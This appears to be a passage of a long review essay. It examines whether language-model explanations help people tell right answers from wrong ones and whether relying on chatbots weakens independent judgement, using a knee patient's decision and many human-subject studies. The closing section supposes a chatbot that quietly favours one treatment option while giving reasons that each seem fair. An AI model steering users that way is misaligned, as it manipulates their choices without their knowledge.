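The company behind a commercial chatbot can meet all of these requirements. Outside researchers can meet them only for open models, and influence estimates also require the training text, which many developers of open models do not publish. A hospital that ran an open model could hire someone to examine it, at least for advice that many patients receive, but it seems unlikely to do so for every reply.

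The public can try some of the tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and autoencoders for several open models, and the website Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration. But if the patient pasted her question there, she would learn about the open model's internal states, not those of the chatbot that advised her. A commercial chatbot gives her at most a list of links and a summary of its reasoning trace, and neither shows what caused the answer.

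The remaining method is to delete parts of her message and see whether the reply changes. She cannot see the probabilities, so she has to send each version in many new chats and count the replies. Suppose physiotherapy comes first in 12 of 20 replies to her full message and in 7 of 20 when she leaves out her age. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. If the counts were 60 out of 100 and 35 out of 100, it would do so less than one time in a thousand. She cannot delete the company's hidden instructions. The company could run these comparisons for her and include those instructions, but testing just ten sentences this way would take 100 replies to the full message and 100 with each sentence deleted, or 1,100 replies to explain one.

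## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

A patient is more likely to read the reasons given for a model's recommendation and decide whether to believe them than to send a thousand messages to test the model. Researchers have run many experiments on how well people judge such reasons. In most of them, the explanation is a text or picture supporting the model's answer, and the researchers measure its effect on the reader without checking whether it is faithful.

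### What to measure

Acceptance of right answers is the share of a model's correct answers that a person follows or judges to be correct. Acceptance of wrong answers is the same share for its incorrect answers, and it measures over-reliance. Error recovery is a stricter test because the person must reject the wrong answer and find the right one. Someone who rejects answer A, which is wrong, and picks answer C, which is also wrong, has avoided over-reliance but not recovered from the error. Confidence is how sure people say they are.

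Explanations help people tell answers apart if they widen the gap between acceptance of right answers and acceptance of wrong ones. Suppose that people accept 70% of a chatbot's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and that with explanations they accept 85% and 65%. (These figures are invented.) The gap is 20 points both times, so people are no better at telling the answers apart. They have only become readier to say yes. The effect on their judgements depends on how good the chatbot is:

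| Right answers per hundred | Correct judgements without explanations | Correct judgements with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 56 + 10 = 66 | 68 + 7 = 75 |
| 50 | 35 + 25 = 60 | 42.5 + 17.5 = 60 |
| 20 | 14 + 40 = 54 | 17 + 28 = 45 |

In each sum, the first number is how many right answers people accepted, and the second is how many wrong answers they rejected. Trust rose by the same amount in all three rows, so finding that explanations increase trust doesn't show whether they help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Even a rise in accuracy can be misleading if the model is usually right, because people would also have done better by accepting every answer.

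### Science problems that readers could not solve

Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied older AI systems and found that explanations made people more likely to agree with recommendations, whether or not these were correct. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) looked for the same effect with language models. They showed high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most did not know enough to solve the problems. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong. The study had five groups of 25 people.

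| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

The paper also reports overall accuracy, which allows a check. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted, R, and the share of wrong answers rejected, 100 − W. Acceptance of wrong answers is therefore

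W = R + 100 − 2 × accuracy.

Applying this calculation to the paper's separate figures for R and accuracy gives acceptance rates for wrong answers of about 53% with no explanation, 55% with the trace, 52% with the summary, 58% with the one-sided argument and 47% with arguments for and against. These rates differ slightly from those in the table, but in both sets the trace changed acceptance of wrong answers by at most two percentage points.

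In their abstract, Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided arguments "increase user acceptance of LLM predictions regardless of their correctness", and that only arguments both for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. This describes one-sided arguments fairly well, since they raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but it doesn't fit the results for traces. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones as before, and their overall accuracy of 60.4% equalled that of the group that saw both sides. Palod and colleagues also write that explanations raised "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but in their own figures false trust was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation.

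The samples are too small to rank the five formats. Each group judged about a hundred wrong answers, so the difference between accepting 54% of them with no explanation and 47% with both sides is about seven judgements. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about three times in ten. The rise in acceptance of right answers with the trace, from 60% to 75%, is harder to attribute to chance, but it is one of several comparisons and the paper reports no significance tests for them. People accepted wrong answers least often with two-sided explanations, so these are worth testing on more people, especially for decisions in which following a mistake does more harm than ignoring good advice.

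Palod and colleagues also asked whether the explanation had helped people understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the traces, even though a different model had written the arguments afterwards and only the traces came from the process that led to the answer. People's sense of having understood was also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful.

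### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Explanations can fail with one kind of problem and work well with another. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, began with puzzles in which one panel is missing from a grid of shapes. They had 27 students answer alone, then showed them the model's answer, and finally added an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the model. Seeing the model's answer raised the students' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but not their average confidence, which went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale. Adding the explanation raised their confidence to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

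A second experiment with these puzzles gave separate groups of 20 students different kinds of help from a model that was wrong on four out of ten puzzles. Students who read a verbal explanation recovered from 16.2% of the model's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the model's probability for each option. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, and no addition clearly improved accuracy over the answer alone.

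Cohen and colleagues then used logic questions from the American law-school admission test, again with 20 students in each group. The model this time was ChatGPT-5, and they selected questions on which it was right six times out of ten.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
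| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model was right 60% of the time, so the students' accuracy is 0.6 × acceptance of right answers + 0.4 × error recovery. The model's explanation raised accuracy by 24 points, of which 16 came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. The students did better than the model, so they were not simply copying it, but they still failed to correct more than half of its errors. The paper gives the same test statistic for error recovery and accuracy, which may be a copying error, so the strength of the statistical evidence for better recovery is unclear.

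The contrast may arise because a logic question and its explanation are both text, so a reader can compare them line by line. With the puzzles, the reader has to turn a verbal description back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues say they cannot isolate the cause, because the experiments also used different models and the explanations differed in quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which explained the puzzles, had trouble counting the shapes in some of them.

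### More reliance and more confidence

Readers have almost nothing to compare some predictions with. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. They saw a short table of facts, such as study time and parents' education, and a prediction by GPT-4o. Some received no explanation, while others read a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive one.

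None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the model more often when they read an explanation, but the increase was statistically significant only for neutral explanations. The extremely persuasive explanations seem to have put some readers off, and people took longer to decide after reading them. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, and that people who saw only the prediction were better at recognizing when to ignore it.

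Length can have a similar effect to persuasion. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. They scored these estimates by the chance that a person gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. If a person gives two right answers 90% and 70%, and two wrong answers 80% and 60%, the right answer has the higher probability in three of the four right-wrong pairs, for a score of 0.75.

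Readers of the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60 at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so the explanations failed to convey much of the information in those probabilities. Readers also overestimated how reliable the answers to the multiple-choice questions were. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging which answers were right.

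Steyvers and colleagues used models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o), but *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports a similar range of 0.70 to 0.85 for models' confidence in later work on factual questions. Even if an explanation conveyed this confidence perfectly, a reader would still miss many of the errors.

### Sources and contradictions

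People are better at telling right answers from wrong ones when an explanation includes something that can conflict with the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people hard factual questions with two possible answers. Each person saw right and wrong answers, with or without an explanation and with or without three links to sources.

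| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted wrong answers often in every condition because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong unaided. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as an explanation should. When an answer came with both an explanation and sources, people accepted wrong answers nearly as often as when it came with neither. Commercial chatbots that search the web usually provide both.

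The sources helped partly because, as the researchers found, all of them were real and relevant and they tended to be accurate. A reader who opened one beside a wrong answer could therefore discover that the two conflicted. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on any. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same pattern in other research, where links can reduce over-reliance even though few people inspect the evidence behind them. Some of Kim's participants wrote that simply having links made an answer more credible, which would be a bad reason to accept an answer whose links were irrelevant.

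People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. One wrong reply stated that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 430 million for the continent and 213 million for Brazil, which is only about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planted them, so those questions may have differed in other ways.

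### Can the reader check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. This hypothesis would explain such mixed results. They use a maze as an example. If a program reports only that there is a way out, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it draws the route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding the route.

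Faithfulness matters little on this view, at least for a single decision. A program could find the route by one method and draw it by another, and the drawing would be just as useful. A complete list of a model's weights would be faithful, but nobody could use it to check an answer. An engineer looking for a fault in the model would still need a faithful explanation.

Fok and Weld classified 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI system outperformed both the system alone and people alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's confidence without an explanation had also worked. However, Fok and Weld classified the results after they were known, and whether an explanation allows checking is partly a matter of judgement.

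A better test is to vary how much effort checking takes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked 340 people which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its suggestion, and others also saw its route highlighted. The highlighting reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which took the most work to solve alone, but made no difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. In further experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to follow, and people relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

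Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. If so, over-reliance is not simply a flaw in human thinking, and explanations don't inevitably make it worse. But the result for medium mazes went against the researchers' prediction, so a modest saving in effort may not be enough to reduce over-reliance. The explanations also made errors unusually easy to spot, because whenever the AI chose the wrong exit, its highlighted route went through a wall. A language model's argument for a wrong answer may have no such visible fault.

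The later experiments mostly agree with the hypothesis. Nobody can check from a table of facts whether a particular student will pass, and explanations did not help there. Readers could check the Brazilian figures, and some did. The logic questions fit the hypothesis less clearly. Fok and Weld had concluded from 2021 work by Bansal and colleagues that written explanations for such questions don't let people verify the answers. Cohen and colleagues reused the expert explanations from that work, which raised accuracy by 7 points, while ChatGPT-5's explanations of the same kind of question raised it by 24. Perhaps the newer explanations were easier to check. But if researchers can decide this only after seeing whether people did better, the hypothesis can't predict results, because it would fit any of them. A fair test would have one group rate how easy the explanations are to check before another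 group uses them.

How well people check an answer also depends on what they already know. In Palod's experiment, people who said they knew the solution to a problem judged 80% of the answers correctly without an explanation, so adding one could help only a little. People who said they could not solve the problem judged 47% of the answers correctly without a trace and 59% with one. The subgroups are small, but the results suggest that explanations help most when people cannot produce the answer themselves but can still recognise faults in it.

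Experts have more knowledge to check an explanation against. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced quiz players working with AI teammates over 24 matches. The players gave their own answer first and then saw two AI answers with explanations. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their first answers and 59.4% for an AI teammate picked at random. They abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited particular clues in the question. This result is observational, so clearer explanations may simply have come with easier questions.

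Even these players often used the wrong cues. A coherent argument that showed an understanding of the question was a good sign that the AI was right, but the players relied on quotations and wording that resembled the question. When one of the two AI teammates agreed with a player's wrong answer, the player failed to adopt the other's correct answer 64.5% of the time. A patient who already favours surgery and finds one chatbot that agrees with her could likewise fail to accept correct advice from another.

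Better models may also make the remaining errors harder to find. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measure how well an explanation exposes errors. They sort answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly without the explanation. They then calculate how often the rater judges correctly with the explanation in each group, and average the four rates equally. A rater who accepts every answer is always correct in the two groups of right answers and always mistaken in the two groups of wrong ones, and so scores 0.5 however accurate the model is.

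The most accurate of seven models tended to score among the lowest on this measure, mainly because their wrong answers came with convincing explanations. Rewriting an explanation in a simpler or more orderly style did not reliably raise the score. On factual questions, the score rose by only 0.03 to 0.09 when a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones in the text. Almost all of these ratings came from other language models. In the one test with people, 19 students judged 83.6% of mathematics answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one. This also suggests that explanations add little for readers who can already do the task.

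### The patient's decision

The patient could read the chatbot's reasons closely and still gain little from her impression of them. Suppose the chatbot gives the right advice to 88 of every 100 people who send the same message she did, and that they judge its advice as well as Palod's participants judged arguments for and against. They would accept about 60 of the right replies and 6 of the wrong ones. About 91% of the replies they accepted would be right, barely more than the 88% if they had accepted every reply. Of the 35 or so they rejected, 28 would also have been right. The rates might well differ for her decision, which is not an exam problem, but the example shows that a weak ability to tell right answers from wrong ones adds little when the source is already fairly reliable.

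She can do better by separating what she can check from what she can't. When the chatbot writes "At your age most tears come from wear, and those usually do well with exercise", she can check almost nothing except her age. She can't tell from the sentence how often such tears do well, or whether hers is one of them. The chatbot could instead write, "This advice assumes that you had no injury and that your knee doesn't lock." She knows better than anyone whether those assumptions are true. If her knee locks, she has a reason to doubt the recommendation, even if she has no medical training and the sentence doesn't faithfully describe how the model produced the recommendation.

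With a link to a trial, she can also check whether it supports physiotherapy and whether the patients resembled her, but she would need her doctor to judge whether the trial was well designed. Fok and Weld include medical applications among the tasks in which explanations usually do not let people verify the answer, and much of that difficulty would remain however well the chatbot wrote.

The patient may also be unable to judge from the outcome whether she was right to follow the advice. Fok and Weld distinguish between judging reliance by outcome, where following advice was appropriate only if it turned out to be correct, and judging it by strategy, where following advice was appropriate if the adviser could be expected to do better than the person alone. In the Dutch trial, nearly a third of the patients who began with physiotherapy later had surgery, but that does not make their first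 choice a mistake. Researchers can count wrong answers in the experiments because each question has one right answer. For the patient, the better treatment also depends on how much the coming year matters to her compared with the next ten, and on whether she would rather wait before choosing.

These findings matter for informed consent. If the patient brings the surgeon a chatbot's explanation and feels sure of her decision, her confidence is weak evidence that she understands the decision, because explanations in the experiments often raised confidence or agreement without improving judgement. The surgeon still has to find out whether the reasons apply to her knee, and could ask her what would make physiotherapy the wrong choice. The conversation should also include an argument for the treatment she did not choose, since consent requires her to know the alternatives whether or not two-sided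 explanations turn out to reduce errors.

Kim's participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time when they saw a wrong answer on its own, and 28% of the time when it came with an explanation. A patient who has read a satisfying paragraph about wear and exercise may never ask whether it matters that her knee locks, so the surgeon may have to start the questioning.

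## Does relying on model answers weaken independent judgement?

The worry that chatbots weaken judgement covers three claims: that people use their own judgement less while a model is at hand, that they become less willing to admit ignorance, and that they later judge worse without the model. Only the third is about a damaged capacity. A patient who stops asking questions once she has a satisfying answer hasn't necessarily become worse at asking them. Researchers can test for such damage only by taking the model away.

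### Thinking less with a model at hand

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically in 59% of them. Compared with working unaided, they said recalling facts took less mental effort in 72% of the tasks where it mattered, and organising ideas in 79%. Evaluating the work took less effort in only 55% and more in 16%, presumably because they had to check the AI's output.

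Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, halved the odds that they reported thinking critically about a task. If workers at one level of confidence thought critically about 60% of their tasks (odds of 3 to 2), workers one point higher would think critically about roughly 43% (odds of 3 to 4). Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task raised the odds by about 30%.

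These correlations don't show that confidence in AI makes people think less. Someone who asks ChatGPT to make a short message sound more professional has good reason to trust it and little reason to scrutinise the result. A sales representative with a daily quota told the researchers there was no time to ponder, while a nurse checked a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetics against her hospital's guidelines. Lee and colleagues point out that "less effort" could mean the same thinking with better support, thinking handed to the machine, less thinking altogether, or less work. Participants also couldn't report skipping a check that had never occurred to them.

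Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities about their habits instead of single tasks. Students who trusted AI more used it more routinely. A student whose use was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) reported 0.66 standard deviations less reflection, 0.41 less critical thinking and 0.21 less need to understand the material. Previous experience with AI did not protect students from this pattern.

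Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a "cognitive debt cycle", in which routine use weakens students' habits and weaker habits lead to more use. But they surveyed each student only once, and they acknowledge that they can report only associations. The weaker habits may have come first, since a student who never cared why a formula works has an obvious motive for handing the problem set to a chatbot. They also didn't test the students' thinking, so the survey can't show how well the students would reason without a chatbot.

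Random assignment helps address whether reliance on models or weaker judgement came first. In a 2025 experiment by Yizhou Fan and colleagues with 117 participants, ChatGPT improved people's essays but produced no detectable gain in learning, and activity records showed that they monitored their own work less. Aysa Fan (2026) describes the experiment in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review of the evidence. People probably think less about many tasks when a model is available. Whether that matters depends on the task, since most emails, for example, don't need much thought.

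### Giving up "I don't know"

Independent judgement includes being willing to hold off forming a view, as the patient would if she waited for a doctor to examine her knee. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this willingness in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as which vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, but were never told its name. The researchers had chosen details that online texts seldom mention, so the model's answers were nearly always wrong. The model replied live in experiment 1a, while participants in the later experiments saw saved replies. In experiment 4 the advice appeared automatically,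 as AI summaries now do above search results.

Experiments 2 to 4 also varied the stakes. Half the participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten for each wrong one and received nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
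| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The fall from 44% to 3% is the largest of the five, but the other four show the same pattern. Across the unpaid groups in experiments 2 to 4, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Only experiment 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose from 29.6 to 75.9 among unpaid participants and from 37.7 to 73.5 among paid participants.

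People with AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. They still recognised when they were unsure. In experiment 2, unpaid participants asked for advice on an average of 5.4 questions out of six, and asking is a way of admitting uncertainty. But people almost entirely lost their willingness to stay undecided once they had seen an answer.

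The fall may be partly due to how the researchers counted. They treated blank replies and random typing as suspended judgement, along with "I don't know". Some participants without AI may not have bothered to answer properly, whereas those with AI had an answer they could easily copy.

#### What payment changed

Under the payment rule, an answer is worth giving only if it has a better than even chance of being right. Paid participants without AI in experiment 3 came close to that standard. They answered 59% of the questions and got 27% of all questions right, so about 46% of their answers were correct, and they lost an average of half a cent per question. Those with AI answered 92% and got 16% of all questions right, so only about 17% of their answers were correct, and they lost an average of six cents per question.

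Payment made people more careful. With payment, those who could choose whether to consult the AI did so less often, 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in experiment 2 and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in experiment 3. Payment also raised the share of right answers in all three experiments when AI was available. The AI's advice was no better, so people must have been more willing to do without it or overrule it.

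Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline to answer more often, and that having AI would weaken this effect. They found that payment had modest effects, roughly similar in size with and without AI. They conclude that AI changes people's willingness to withhold judgement rather than their ability to. That is encouraging, although paying ten cents a question closed little of the gap.

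#### What the engineered questions show

The advice was almost always wrong, but the participants didn't know that the assistant was unreliable. If a participant believed it was right three times in four, she would expect each copied answer to earn an average of 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 cents, and declining would seem a mistake. The average confidence of about 75 is roughly what such a belief would produce.

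On this reading, people kept their usual standard for answering but misjudged how reliable the assistant was. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest instead that a fluent answer lowers the standard, so that people feel they know enough sooner than they should. Their experiments can't separate the two explanations. Telling some participants how often the assistant was wrong would help separate them, because people who had only misjudged its reliability should then go back to declining to answer.

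The experiments also don't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the question about Monica's vehicle when the researchers tried them, but frequently got the others right. Nobody has tested whether people stop declining to answer to the same extent when the advice is usually correct and answering would often be sensible. No group in the experiments received the same wrong details from a person or a web page, so the effect may not be specific to AI.

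### What happens when the model is gone

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions for about 15 minutes, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone had to work on three more questions alone. The table shows the results for these three questions.

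| Task | People analysed | Solved, never had AI | Solved, after AI | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but participants with AI could pass that test without being able to do fractions. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test that everyone took beforehand. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

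A real effect on solving remained, but it may have more to do with motivation than ability. Participants received a flat fee and lost nothing by skipping, and those in the AI group had just lost the AI's help. Liu and colleagues tested participants immediately afterwards and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

In the repeated fractions experiment, scores on the last problems varied with how people used the assistant. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the problems, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. People who had the assistant but never used it solved 89%, while those who never had it solved 77%. Having an assistant they didn't use is unlikely to have raised people's scores by 12 points, so the people who chose these different approaches probably differed from the start.

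#### Learning something new

Other trials tested people who were studying. In a trial published in 2025, Bastani and colleagues gave some of about a thousand high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), these students did 48% better in practice than students without access, but 17% worse on a later unaided exam. A version that gave hints caused no detectable loss. Aysa Fan also reports a 2026 trial by Shen and Tamkin, in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz than those who learned it without AI.

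Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a trial with 211 participants. Access to an assistant while studying raised unaided test scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Aysa Fan notes that the gains were concentrated among people who had the assistant explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their advantage when they could no longer use it, though both groups had chosen how to use the assistant.

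The students in that trial learned more without rating their own knowledge any higher. People can also overrate their own performance after using AI. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants played a game in which they tried to hold as many of 64 discs as possible. Those with AI averaged 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without it. When the AI group later played alone, they had no reliable advantage, yet they rated their unaided success more highly than the other group rated theirs. Both results are reasons to be cautious about surveys that ask people how AI has affected their thinking.

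Most of these trials concern skills that people were still learning. Aysa Fan distinguishes using an existing capability from forming a new one. A student who lets a chatbot do her mathematics practice may never learn the subject, but she hasn't lost an ability she once had.

#### Weeks, months and years

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study a topic with or without ChatGPT. ScienceAlert reports that in a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the other group 6.85. This is a lasting difference in how much students remembered from one assignment, but it doesn't show that the ChatGPT group had become worse at weighing evidence.

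*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring judgement. It followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants first judged alone whether news items were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and finally judged new items alone.

Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points during the discussions. But accuracy on new items immediately after the discussions was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people missed more fakes. Rani and colleagues warn that AI "may ultimately degrade long-term misinformation detection abilities".

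The researchers' own figures give only weak support for the idea that participants' skill declined. If it had, participants should also have done worse at the start of the later sessions, before they saw the chatbot. Their accuracy at that point was 6.8 points lower in week four, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been no decline. The researchers suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue explains at least part of the larger fall. The study had no group that judged the news for four weeks without AI, so the participants may simply have grown bored.

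Experienced professionals have more skill to lose than learners. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of colonoscopies at several clinics. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The AI analyses images and is not a language model. Other things, such as which patients came, may also have changed between the two periods, so the comparison can't isolate the AI's effect.

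*Faster Completion, Less Learning* has the longest record, covering millions of interactions on an online mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. Students spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI can easily solve. Their results on supervised tests of what they remembered fell, while their unsupervised results rose. One would expect this if many students had used chatbots for the work, but the researchers did not assign anyone to use one.

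None of these studies shows that using a language model causes a lasting loss of the ability to judge independently, or that years of daily use are harmless. There is much better evidence that people perform worse minutes or days after using one, though this depends heavily on the task and on what they asked the model to do. Aysa Fan concludes that no finding so far justifies a claim about whole populations in either direction, because the trials that measure unaided ability are small and the records of millions of conversations don't measure it.

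### Calculators, books and experts

People have always relied on tools or other people for part of their thinking, and there have always been objections. Lee and colleagues mention that Socrates objected to writing, Trithemius to printing and arithmetic teachers to calculators. An adult who has forgotten long division is seldom worse off, because a calculator is nearly always available and nearly always right. This is a good argument against the view that judging less is bad in itself, and it shows that losing a skill can be acceptable if a tool does the job better.

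The comparison is weaker for people who are still learning. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can do fractions, but a child who never masters them will struggle with algebra. Schools coped with earlier machines by teaching the harder work that machines couldn't do. Aysa Fan observes that students now hand over much of that work too. In 574,740 student conversations that Anthropic classified, the most common kinds of delegated thinking were creating (39.8%) and analysing (30.2%). Those labels don't measure how much students learned, since a student may ask for an analysis to study it.

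A calculator's user also has to decide what to calculate. The patient can use one to work out what share of the people in a trial went on to have surgery, but only after she has decided that this number matters. A chatbot selects the number for her and may leave out the fact she would have asked about.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues draw a similar contrast with search engines, which return documents for users to compare, whereas a chatbot merges its sources into one answer. The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. A printed encyclopedia also gave its readers a single answer, and Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which searching the internet made people overrate how well they could explain things. A more important difference may be that every reader of an encyclopedia sees the same page, so one reader can find a mistake on behalf of the rest. A chatbot writes a new reply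 for each person, so perhaps no one else will ever see its mistake about the patient's knee.

People seem to treat advice from human experts, the closest comparison, more warily. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people usually move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, even when moving further would make them more accurate. Their own participants mostly adopted the AI's answer outright. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because few people have an existing opinion about Monica's car to hold on to. A fairer test would attribute the same film advice to a person.

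A person who delegates to any source still has to judge whether it is good enough for the question. The participants in the film experiments misjudged this. People have long delegated, but that doesn't excuse the error, because delegating well has always depended on knowing when to stop. Chatbots make that harder by answering questions about film trivia and torn cartilage in much the same tone.

How much a lost skill matters also depends on who loses it. The patient may face this decision only once, so never becoming good at it does her little harm. Lee and colleagues cite Bainbridge's irony of automation, in which machines take over the routine cases and leave people the exceptions, for which they no longer get any practice. A surgeon who let software decide how to treat every ordinary knee would be badly prepared for an unusual one, and the patient relies on the surgeon to notice when the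 chatbot is wrong.

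## Can models steer opinion in ways that no single explanation reveals?

Suppose the knee patient has chosen physiotherapy and asks the chatbot whether to attend a clinic or exercise at home with an app. Suppose too that the evidence favours neither for people like her, so an even-handed chatbot would recommend each about half the time. This one recommends the clinic 60% of the time, explaining that a therapist can correct her technique. Otherwise it recommends the app, explaining that she can exercise daily without travelling. Both are good reasons, and each may be a faithful account of what produced that reply.

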